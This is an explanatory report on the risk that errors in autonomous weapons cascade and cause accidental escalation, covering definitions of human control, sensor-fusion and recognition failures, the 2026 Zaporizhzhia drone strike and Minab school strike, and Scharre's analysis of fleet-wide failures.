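# Cascading errors in autonomous weapons and the risk of accidental escalation

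## What are autonomous weapons, and what would a cascade of errors be?

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone approving each one. Warships have carried simple examples since the 1980s, and both sides in the war in Ukraine are now testing cheap drones that look for targets with image-recognition software. Such weapons raise legal and ethical questions, but they also pose a safety risk, because one that picks the wrong target might kill friendly troops or civilians. Other weapons running the same software might make the same mistake before anyone notices, and in a tense moment an enemy might retaliate for an attack that nobody ordered. Paul Scharre examined this danger in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. At the time, he could still write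 that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist".

### Who picks the target

American debates mostly borrow their definitions from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which governs how the American armed forces develop and use autonomous weapons. The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Selecting means identifying the particular target or group of targets to attack. A drone is therefore not autonomous just because it has no pilot on board. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) points out that a person steers the familiar kind of military drone from a distance and controls its weapons at all times.

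Specialists classify weapons by the role a person plays in the decisions that lead to an attack. A weapon with a person *in the loop* is semi-autonomous, meaning that it attacks only what someone has chosen or approved. One example is the HARM, an American missile that homes in on radar signals. A pilot judges that a particular enemy radar is a legitimate target and launches the missile, which switches on its seeker in flight, finds the radar and destroys it. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, acknowledged the limits of this control in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. He told Schneider that nobody supervises such a missile after launch, and that the radar might turn out to be on top of a school.

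A supervised autonomous weapon, with a person *on the loop*, attacks on its own while someone watches and can stop it. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships from missiles, works this way when an operator switches it to automatic because more missiles are coming in than the crew could handle. The Pentagon still counts it as autonomous, since it needs nothing more from the crew once it is running.

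When a person is *out of the loop*, nobody can watch the weapon and correct it in time. The usual example is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, or explosive drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive into. Its operators choose the area, and its own sensor finds a radar there to attack.

These categories matter to Scharre because they determine how long a malfunctioning weapon keeps failing. A semi-autonomous weapon stops and waits for human approval, so one mistake need not lead to another. A supervisor needs time to notice a problem, decide on a response and get the command through. Scharre compares a weapon with no human in the loop to a household thermostat, whose owner learns whether it worked only after coming home. Human approval can also fail because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

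In practice, a weapon's category can depend on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the Altius drones of the American company Anduril as able to carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Changing that procedure would put the same drones in a different category.

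The definitions are also unclear about groups of targets. American policy lets a semi-autonomous weapon attack a "specific target group" that an operator has chosen, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Suppose a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes ago, and the tanks have since scattered. According to Just Security, it is unclear from the definitions whether the swarm may hunt them one by one. Campaigners sometimes define autonomy differently. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), published by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, treats a weapon as autonomous when sensor input, rather than a person's direct input, triggers the use of force.

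A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to people, who then decide. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it does not fire anything itself. The Pentagon says its AI is limited to decision support, as an official told Bloomberg News for a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Bloomberg's reporters had also read a revision of American targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, that describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them.

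When it comes to errors, the two sorts of machine differ less than their definitions suggest. If an officer accepts a wrong recommendation within seconds, the result is much the same as if the weapon had selected the target itself.

### From detection to attack

Whatever the weapon, an attack runs through roughly the same steps. Take a ship that expects a missile attack.

- **Detect.** The ship's radar picks up an echo that stands out from the background.
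- **Track.** Software joins successive echoes into a running record of one object, with its position, speed and supposed identity. Operators call this record a track.
- **Identify.** A person or a program compares the track with what missiles, fighters and airliners usually look like. The ship may also send an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio question that friendly aircraft answer automatically.
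- **Decide.** Someone, or some program, settles whether the object is a target, whether the rules permit an attack, and which of several objects to take first.
- **Fire.** The weapon launches, and a guided one steers itself over the last stretch.
- **Assess.** The crew or the system checks whether the shot hit, whether it hit the right thing, and whether to fire again.

The US Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track and identify possible targets, rank them, time the shot and home in, as long as the operator chooses the target. A person can therefore remain in the loop while getting nearly all their information about the target from a machine.

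An error can enter at any step, and each step builds on the result of the one before. A false echo can become a false track. A correct track with the wrong identity can lead to an accurate shot at the wrong aircraft. Assessment is when a crew could learn that the first shot was a mistake and hold back the second, but it is easy to overlook because it comes after the damage is done.

### Errors, cascades and escalation

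The US Department of Defense defines an *unintended engagement* as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable harm to bystanders. An example would be a coastal battery that mistakes a rescue helicopter for a cruise missile and shoots it down. Soldiers call it fratricide when the victims are their own or allied forces.

The department defines *failure* broadly. The term covers coding errors, malfunctions, operators' mistakes, jamming, decoys, unforeseen situations, and spoofing, which means sending a sensor false signals that pass for real ones. Under this definition, a weapon has failed if an enemy tricks it, even if all its parts are working.

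A *cascade* is a chain in which one error causes further errors, in the same weapon, in other weapons or in the people who rely on them. For example, a radar mislabels an airliner as a bomber, the network passes the label to three missile batteries, and their commander takes their agreement as confirmation. Many weapons can also fail together without passing errors to each other. Scharre warns that a software flaw in one weapon is likely to be present in every identical one, so large numbers could fail at once.

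Escalation means that a conflict widens or grows more violent. *Deliberate* escalation is what leaders intend, as when a government bombs an enemy's capital to force a surrender, knowing that the war will grow. *Inadvertent* escalation happens when one side intends an act but does not know that it crosses a line the other side has drawn, as when an air force destroys a radar to protect its bombers, unaware that the enemy depends on that radar for warning of a nuclear attack. *Accidental* escalation results from an act that nobody on the attacking side intended. For example, a patrol drone sinks a neighbour's coastguard boat that its software misidentified as hostile, and the neighbour shells the drone's base.

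An autonomous weapon's mistake leads most directly to accidental escalation. But a government that finds its boat sunk has to guess which kind of escalation it is facing.

### What is in use now

Horowitz told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with simple rule-following software. The early ones were mainly air defences that shoot at incoming projectiles, such as the Phalanx and Goalkeeper. PAX notes that these have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also covers long-range air defences such as the Patriot, systems that protect tanks from incoming fire, robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons.

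American policy is less strict about the defensive end of this range. The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to review new autonomous weapons that use lethal force, but it exempts supervised weapons that protect a ship or base from sudden or massed attack and fire only at objects, not people. The department's directive does not forbid weapons at the offensive end, and the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

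Weapons that search for their own targets were long rare. CNAS (2014) found only one wide-area search-and-attack weapon in use, the Harpy. Other loitering munitions left more decisions to people. Early versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, could chase a target after losing contact with the operator, but the operator had picked the target. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of Turkish Kargu-2 drones against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones were fully autonomous, but the manufacturer, STM, disputes this, according to Just Security.

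Jamming has largely driven the push towards autonomy in Ukraine. A pilot who flies an attack drone by radio often loses the signal just before impact, so engineers on both sides have added software that keeps the drone on course over the last kilometre or so. A person has usually chosen the target by then. When Ukraine struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, the drones could carry on without a signal, but operators still selected the final targets on their screens. The V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator, though that description rests partly on Ukrainian intelligence.

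A Ukrainian drone maker told the magazine *New Scientist* about a test, probably in mid-2024, in which drones found and attacked targets without human control. His account became public in June 2026. According to Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report on the test, a military unit near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar sent quadcopters three to five kilometres towards the front. After about ten minutes, the quadcopters switched to a "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets and attacked whatever it found. They sent back no pictures. The unit later flew piloted drones over the area, found several dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, and inferred that the quadcopters had hit them.

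The drone maker was not present, and Ukraine's defence ministry did not answer questions about the test, so Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats it as unconfirmed. If the account is accurate, the only assessment came after the attack, and the people running the test could not have known until then whether the drones had killed a civilian or a Ukrainian by mistake.

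### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone dived towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front line. It hit the wall of a building next door and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. *The New York Times* reported on 24 August that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined wreckage believed no person was steering the drone. They think operators sent it to the station and onboard AI then took over the targeting, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). It was probably heading for the propane tanks.

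Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet, reports that the drones, a model called Molniya, carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found the Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that costs a few hundred dollars, inside Molniya drones. Ukrainian officials said the module from the 6 July drone was unencrypted, so experts could look at the terrain images stored on it and read the code. They said the code showed what kinds of target the drone's makers had trained it to recognise and attack. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, also reported that the object-recognition code was still readable.

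Some of these findings are stronger evidence than others. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI* observes that a drone without an antenna could simply be following a programmed route. Stored terrain images would help it do that. Only the code is direct evidence of who chose the target, and outsiders depend on specialists from one side of the war to know what it contains. The American reporters themselves saw Nvidia modules in two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed the make from a photograph. But Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the *Times* article.

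The strike and the deaths are well established, and so is the presence of these computers in Russian drones. But the claim that software chose the target on 6 July is an inference, though a reasonable one, from evidence that Ukraine holds. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, said that if the findings hold up, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind. Headlines such as Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) somewhat overstate what is known.

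It is also doubtful that the strike was an accident. The investigators themselves think people chose the petrol station. According to Rzeczpospolita, local services told reporters that Russia had been aiming such drones at fuel pumps and propane tanks as well as military sites. The drone hit a wall instead of the tanks, perhaps because of a fault, but whoever launched it apparently meant to blow up the station. The drone could even be called semi-autonomous, if choosing the station counts as choosing the target and the software only chose where on the site to strike.

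The case also bears on cascades because about six drones flew together and, if the investigators are right, nobody had a link to call any of them back. More such flights are likely. Ukrainian officials date the Russian tests in Zaporizhzhia to May, and former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told the *Times* that Ukraine is testing AI that selects its own targets in Crimea. His statement seems to conflict with what defence-industry sources said in June, according to Lrytas, that the Ukrainian authorities forbid AI in the final stage of an attack.

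A malfunction in weapons like these would widen a war only if several things went wrong in turn. Bad data would have to lead a weapon to attack the wrong target. The same error would have to repeat across many weapons, and the people in charge would have to step in too late. Then an enemy would have to respond with force to attacks that nobody had intended.

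## How does false or conflicting data lead a weapon to the wrong target?

An autonomous weapon relies entirely on its sensor readings, its stored maps and target descriptions, and data from other machines. In *Known Unknowns*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2021) wrote that for the weapon to work as intended, this data must be complete, relevant and accurate, and must match the data that developers used to build and test the system. These requirements are hard to meet in war because conditions change quickly and the enemy tries to hide or deceive. Holland Michel concluded that some failures are certain even though nobody can predict which ones, and called them "known unknowns".

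### How data goes wrong

Every sensor produces some false readings. Some are random noise, such as radar echoes from waves, birds and rain. Others come from faults, where a broken or badly designed part can produce the same error repeatedly. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The usual explanation is that its satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, refused to report a confirmed attack because he reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles (Malvisi, 2026, *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). In 2003 a false missile track led an American Patriot battery in Iraq to shoot down a US Navy jet.

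Missing data is harder to notice, because a radar screen looks the same whether the sky is empty or the radar has missed something. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. A US Army report obtained by the Associated Press found that radar never detected the drone (*Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait*, The Straits Times, 2026). A loudspeaker had announced "all clear" about 20 minutes before it hit, and the soldiers had taken off their helmets. Missing data can also cause a weapon to fire when it should not. A friendly aircraft with a broken transponder does not answer an IFF query, and an air-defence system may treat the lack of a reply as evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

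Stale data was correct when it was recorded but no longer is. If a hospital moves into an abandoned barracks, a target list that nobody has updated will still show the building as a barracks.

Image-recognition software has a related problem, because it learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures while the world keeps changing. Engineers call the resulting loss of accuracy drift. For example, if an army changes its uniforms, a model trained on the old ones has trouble recognising its soldiers (Colijn and Podar, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). Better pictures are hard to collect because military datasets are often small and secret, and public sources offer little variety, according to *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026). Researchers therefore look to civilian data, which may lack the categories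 that matter in war. To test models trained on civilian pictures, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, tanks and military trucks into a single class called "vehicle". This is reasonable for comparing models, but a weapon with only that class could not tell a bus from a tank.

Data sources can also contradict each other. An aircraft may fly like an attacking fighter while its IFF reply identifies it as a friend, or one database may list a building as a depot while another lists it as a clinic. Two sensors can disagree even when both work properly, if they recorded the scene a few seconds apart.

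Finally, an enemy can supply false data on purpose:

- **Spoofing** can give a drone a false satellite position, so that it attacks the right point on its map and the wrong place on the ground.
- **Decoys** imitate a real target. In 2022 Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn Russian cruise missiles.
- **Manipulated images** come from objects that someone has altered so that software misreads them, even though a person might see nothing more than an odd pattern on a vehicle's roof.
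- **Poisoned training data** contains false examples that an enemy has planted. A model that learned from them might ignore one type of enemy launcher, or mistake an allied truck for it.

People using AI can unintentionally add false data to the record. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) describes an American analyst whose AI-assisted report misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo.

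### What happens when sensors disagree

Designers use several sensors because each has different weaknesses. A camera is of little use in thick fog, while radar works in fog but may not distinguish a lorry from a missile launcher. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate of what is there.

The software first has to match the readings by deciding whether a radar echo and a shape in the camera image come from the same object. If it gets this wrong, it may attach one vehicle's identity to another's position. It then needs a rule for settling any disagreement between the readings. Four rules are common, and a system may use several together. The numbers in the examples are illustrative.

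Weighting combines sensor readings by giving more influence to the more accurate sensor. Suppose a radar puts a vehicle 10.0 kilometres away, with a typical error of 50 metres, and a camera puts it at 10.5 kilometres, with a typical error of 100 metres. A standard method weights each reading by one divided by the square of its error, so the radar counts four times as much as the camera and the combined estimate is 10.1 kilometres. The method gives this estimate a typical error of about 45 metres, which is better than either sensor alone, but it would give the same figure however far apart the readings were. A gap of 500 metres is much too large for ordinary error, so one sensor is probably faulty or the two have picked up different vehicles, and there may be nothing at 10.1 kilometres. Weights based on past tests also stay the same when an enemy starts spoofing the radar.

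With **voting**, the system accepts the reading that most of its sensors support. For example, a drone with two ordinary cameras and an infrared sensor might fly over an inflatable tank. Both cameras detect the shape of a tank, while the infrared sensor detects no engine heat. The drone identifies the decoy as a real tank by two votes to one, although the infrared reading is the only evidence that it is a fake.

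**Thresholds** turn a score into a decision. The software might call a track hostile once its combined score passes 0.9. A lower threshold catches more real targets but also flags more harmless tracks, and a higher one does the reverse. Developers choose the threshold using test data, so it may be wrong for a place with more civilian traffic than the data included. If the system passes on only the word "hostile", it can also hide doubt, because the next machine or person receives the same label whether the score was 0.91 or 0.99.

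**Discarding the outlier** means ignoring a reading that is far from the others, or far from where the software predicted the object would be. This removes many harmless glitches, but sometimes the outlier is correct. Once a track has gone wrong, accurate readings will be far from the prediction, and the software may discard the readings that would have corrected it.

Engineers can test how well fusion copes with a bad sensor. *AVID* (2026), a collection of paired visible and infrared pictures of tiny aerial targets, includes a benchmark with seven kinds of simulated damage, such as blur and noise, at five severity levels. Researchers can damage either picture in a pair or both. Damaging only one lets them check whether the clean picture makes up for the bad one.

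### Why agreement can mislead

Fusion also increases confidence when sensors agree. Whether that is justified depends on whether their errors are independent. The following calculation is illustrative.

Suppose a defence system is following 100,000 tracks, of which 100 are hostile and 99,900 are friendly. A sensor that correctly flags 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the friendly ones will flag 99 hostile tracks and 999 friendly ones. That is 1,098 flagged tracks in total, so each has about a 9% chance of being hostile. The sensor is accurate, but friendly tracks are so much more common that false flags outnumber correct ones.

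A second sensor that is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently would flag about 98 of the 99 hostile tracks that the first sensor flagged, but only about 10 of the 999 friendly tracks that the first sensor flagged by mistake. Of the 108 tracks that both sensors flagged, 98 would be hostile, or about 91%.

If both sensors draw on the same corrupted feed, however, the second flags exactly the tracks that the first flagged, including all 999 friendly ones. A track with two flags still has a 9% chance of being hostile, but the system acts as if the chance were 91%. If it fired at every such track, about ten of every eleven targets would be friendly.

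The same calculation is shorter using odds. Before any flag, the odds that a track is hostile are 1 to 999. Each independent flag multiplies those odds by 99, because a hostile track is 99 times as likely as a friendly one to be flagged. A second flag that only repeats the first leaves the odds unchanged.

Even a small overlap in the sensors' errors makes their agreement much less reliable. If only a tenth of each sensor's false alarms came from a shared fault that always triggers both, and everything else were independent, about 108 friendly tracks would get two flags, instead of 10. The chance that a track with two flags is hostile would fall from 91% to about 48%.

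Operators may struggle to tell that sensors share a fault. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) points out that components of complex systems share many connections like this, so it is not always clear which one caused a failure.

The chance that a flagged track is hostile also depends on the proportion of all tracks that are hostile. During an air raid, when perhaps one track in ten is hostile, a single flag from the same sensor would have a 92% chance of being correct. In a tense period before any fighting, hostile tracks are rare, so most flags are false. Shooting down a friendly or neutral aircraft could also do the most political harm during this period.

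### How much accuracy do recognition models lose?

The best-known demonstrations of fooled image classifiers used models that are now long out of date. In 2017, researchers at MIT 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle. In 2021, OpenAI reported that its model CLIP labelled an apple as an iPod after someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 are better evidence, although they come from research models and not from weapons in service.

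Some of the largest losses in accuracy occur when the surroundings change. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested software that recognises vehicles in synthetic aperture radar images of the ground, which can be made at night and through cloud. A network learned to tell 40 types of civilian vehicle apart using images of them on sandstone and bare soil. It identified 96.8% correctly in new images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in images from factory, urban and woodland scenes.

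The network had apparently learned a good deal about the ground as well as the vehicles. When Shaya trained one on pictures with the vehicle blanked out, it still identified the missing vehicle 75.6% of the time in familiar scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in new ones. Training on the vehicle alone raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, which is still poor. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced the dataset, had also found no good way to deal with changes of scene and viewing angle. Telling 40 models of vehicle apart is harder than telling a tank from a bus, so these figures probably exaggerate how often a weapon would make a serious mistake.

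Shaya's other experiment may be more worrying for users of such software. Military reference libraries hold pictures of most vehicles from most angles, but they have gaps. Shaya imitated these gaps by withholding pictures of some vehicles from the angle used in the test. When the nearest pictures of those vehicles were 45 degrees away, the network identified only 9.0% of them correctly and mistook 89.5% for vehicles it had seen from the test angle. Accuracy was higher, at 22.4%, when the network had no pictures of any vehicle from that angle. When only some vehicles' pictures were withheld, the network still identified 68.6% of the other vehicles correctly, so a user might have thought it was working fairly well.

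Camouflage can also cause a detector to misidentify vehicles. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector at TNO, a Dutch defence research institute, on 360 pictures of military vehicles without camouflage. Its score for locating vehicles and naming their type fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100 when the vehicles had foliage, netting, or special camouflage paint and covers. Most were still plainly visible, and the detector's main difficulty was telling similar types apart. The test included the Russian T-90 and German Leopard 2 tanks, so this kind of confusion could lead a weapon to fire on friendly forces.

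The researchers then used an image-generation model to add camouflage to the training pictures, and the score rose back to 69.9. Developers can therefore recover part of the loss if they know what to prepare for. However, *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes how models trained on artificial pictures can lose accuracy on real ones, because the two differ.

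Models can also do badly in an unfamiliar region. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences in roads, buildings, vehicles and lighting.

Some image problems hurt detection much more than others. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared detectors, the version that did best on clean images scored about 82 out of 100. Its score fell to about 42 with simulated random noise, but by only two or three points with a change in brightness.

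An attacker can fool even a detector that combines two kinds of sensor. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) tested altered objects against detectors that combine visible and infrared images, using drone pictures of vehicles. The attack succeeded 78.4% of the time when the detector had no defence. The best of three common defences reduced this to 52.1%, and the other two barely helped. Alterations designed against one detector often worked on others, so an attacker might not need a copy of the enemy's software. Defences for detectors that look down from the air have been little studied, according to *ARMOR* (2026), which proposes one.

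These experiments support Holland Michel's claim that performance in testing may not carry over to the field. They also suggest that some failures are easier to foresee than the phrase "known unknowns" implies. Shaya found that accuracy fell by 15 to 20 percentage points for every 15 degrees between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Since operators usually know the angle of a radar image, software could send the image to a human analyst whenever the gap is large, but there would be no similar warning for a new kind of decoy.

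### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The strike is the clearest recent example of outdated data leading weapons to the wrong target, although it was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. People approved the target, and the missiles flew to the place that planners had chosen.

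Bloomberg News published the fullest account of how the school was hit, which ran in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies largely on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and American records still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.

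At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main database the military uses for targeting, so the correct information never reached the people choosing targets. A preliminary inquiry found that US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had set the coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a CNN story that KSL ran as *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*.

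*The New York Times* found that targeting officials had used satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school, according to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. But imagery of that age would date from around 2019, when the walls and the football pitch were already there. The images may have been older than reported, or the officials may have misread them.

The site entered the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. Maven, a decision-support system made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data. It helped staff do in minutes much of the target-list preparation that had once taken hours. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the rush left less time to check each one. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's civilian-protection team from ten people to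 one, and nobody from that team reviewed the school site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The officials said some Central Command staff expected Maven to point out old or inconsistent intelligence, though they could not explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Early reports suggested that a chatbot might have helped pick the target. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not itself create targets. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* later concluded that a chatbot had apparently not played a decisive part.

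CNN's sources described a different failure. They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to recheck old intelligence, but commanders ignored them for the sake of speed, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one program and staff relied on another. The Pentagon's own report might settle the matter, but in October officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times's *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

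Palantir has since added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons not to strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the feature had already caught some anomalies. It could help if the staff in February received no warning about the school, but if commanders overrode a warning, another one may make little difference when they are again in a hurry.

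## How can one error become many?

In Minab, an outdated record led to two missiles being fired at one school, but an autonomous weapon can repeat an error many times. If its software mistakes buses for tanks, it may attack every bus it finds, and other weapons with the same software will probably do the same. A network can also pass a false track to units that never detected the object themselves.

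Scharre's 2016 report is mainly about weapons that repeat an error and fleets in which many weapons have the same error. He assumed the weapons would work well under most conditions and could be lawful, at least in places without civilians, and asked what would happen when they failed anyway.

### How much damage can a failing weapon do?

Scharre defines risk as the probability that a weapon stops behaving as its operators intend, together with the consequences if it does. He is more concerned with the consequences, and uses the term *damage potential* for the harm a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it.

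The damage a failure can do depends partly on the weapon's task and surroundings. A failure does more harm if the weapon carries 2,000-pound bombs rather than a taser, and more in a city than in the open sea. The damage also depends on how long the failure lasts, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can reach. Scharre contrasts an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs with a quadcopter carrying a pistol. Both could be fully autonomous, but the bomber could do far more damage.

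The number of wrong attacks a failing weapon makes depends on how often it attacks, how long its supervisor takes to stop it and how much ammunition it has. Suppose it attacks once every 5 seconds, and its supervisor needs 120 seconds to notice the problem, decide what to do and get a stop command through. The weapon makes 120 ÷ 5 = 24 wrong attacks if it has enough ammunition and keeps finding targets. If it carries only eight missiles, it makes eight wrong attacks and runs out after 40 seconds. Cutting the supervisor's delay to 60 seconds would halve the number of wrong attacks in the first case but make no difference in the second, because the missiles would already be gone. A weapon that waits for approval before each attack might make only one mistake, if the operator realises what went wrong.

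Scharre's book *Army of None* compares a failing autonomous weapon to a runaway gun. When a gunner releases the trigger of a machine gun, a part called the sear stops the firing mechanism. If the sear is too worn, the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or someone breaks its feed belt. In 2007, a runaway South African anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers on a firing range, probably because of a mechanical fault.

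A runaway gun fires wherever it is pointing, but a failing autonomous weapon would keep aiming at targets its software had wrongly chosen. The failure could also be harder to notice, because an operator far from the weapon might see nothing unusual, while a gunner knows at once that a gun is out of control. John Hawley, a US Army researcher, told Scharre that the machine does not detect when it is making a mistake.

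### Four weapons with the same faulty seeker

To show how much human control matters, Scharre compares four weapons that attack radars. The HARM and the Harpy are real, and the other two are hypothetical drones. He supposes that all four have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

| Weapon | Who chooses each target? | How long can it search? | Wrong attacks from one launch |
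|---|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | The pilot | About 4.5 minutes at most | One |
| Harpy loitering munition | The weapon | Over 2.5 hours | One |
| Drone that asks for approval | A remote operator | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | One for each mistaken approval |
| Drone that does not ask | The drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles |

The faulty HARM endangers only what is in its seeker's field of view during a short flight. If it hits the wrong target, the pilot can choose not to fire another.

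A Harpy searches a much larger area for much longer, so it is more likely to come across something it mistakes for a radar. Commanders can stop launching Harpies after a mistake, but they may not be able to recall the ones already in the air. If twenty were flying when one hit a friendly radar, the other nineteen might keep searching.

The drone that requires approval could send its operator a picture of the supposed radar and its surroundings. An operator who approved one wrong target could still refuse the next. Without this check, the other drone could keep attacking until it ran out of missiles, possibly across thousands of miles.

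One-way weapons like the Harpy can each attack only once, so the number in the air limits how many wrong attacks they can make, just as the ammunition on board limits a reusable drone. The six or so Russian drones that flew towards Zaporizhzhia could have made at most about six wrong attacks in total. A cheap drone may therefore have little damage potential on its own, but the potential may be large when an army launches hundreds.

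Scharre also expects commanders to use reusable drones differently from single-use weapons such as the Harpy. Launching a Harpy amounts to a decision to use force, because nobody can recover it. The US Navy once had an anti-ship missile that searched for Soviet ships beyond the horizon, but withdrew it in the 1990s. In a Carnegie Council talk about his book *Army of None*, Scharre said one difficulty was knowing when to use the missile. There was little reason to fire an expensive missile without knowing where the enemy's ships were.

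A drone that can return costs much less to send out than one that can't, so a commander might send one on patrol during a crisis, before any fighting had begun. If the drone could attack without approval, it might start the fighting itself. This could happen even if its software worked perfectly, because the target could be a real enemy radar that nobody wanted to attack at that point.

The comparison favours human approval partly because it assumes the operator can recognise the mistake. If the drone sent only the words "enemy radar", the operator might approve every wrong target. Scharre acknowledges in a footnote that the operator needs enough information to make a real decision.

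### What happens when a whole fleet shares a flaw?

Armed forces usually have many copies of a weapon. Scharre argues that they should therefore add up the potential damage from all identical autonomous weapons operating at the same time. John Borrie, a researcher at UNIDIR, warned of "incidents of mass lethality".

People's mistakes tend to vary more than machines' do. Hawley told Scharre that another person in the same position before a friendly-fire accident would probably have judged the situation differently. Common Dreams' *Humanity's Final Arms Race* (2021) compares the difference between human and algorithmic error to the difference between mailing a letter and tweeting, because a single targeting algorithm could control weapons across a whole continent.

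When a single cause makes many units fail, engineers call it a common-mode failure. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup generators to keep its cooling pumps running if it lost power. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's electricity, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the generators. Having 13 gave much less protection than it seemed to, because one flood could disable most of them.

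Software can cause the same problem. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, most of their computer systems failed as they crossed the International Date Line. Testing had not revealed the flaw, even though the crossing was foreseeable. According to the Carnegie Council talk, the aircraft got back only because they were flying with a tanker that did not have the same computers.

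The average number of failures can hide the danger of one error becoming many. Suppose a military has 1,000 weapons, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day, so that on average one fails per day.

If the failures are independent, there is about a 37% chance that none will fail on a given day and about the same chance that exactly one will. The chance that ten or more will fail that day is about one in nine million, so it would happen roughly once in 25,000 years.

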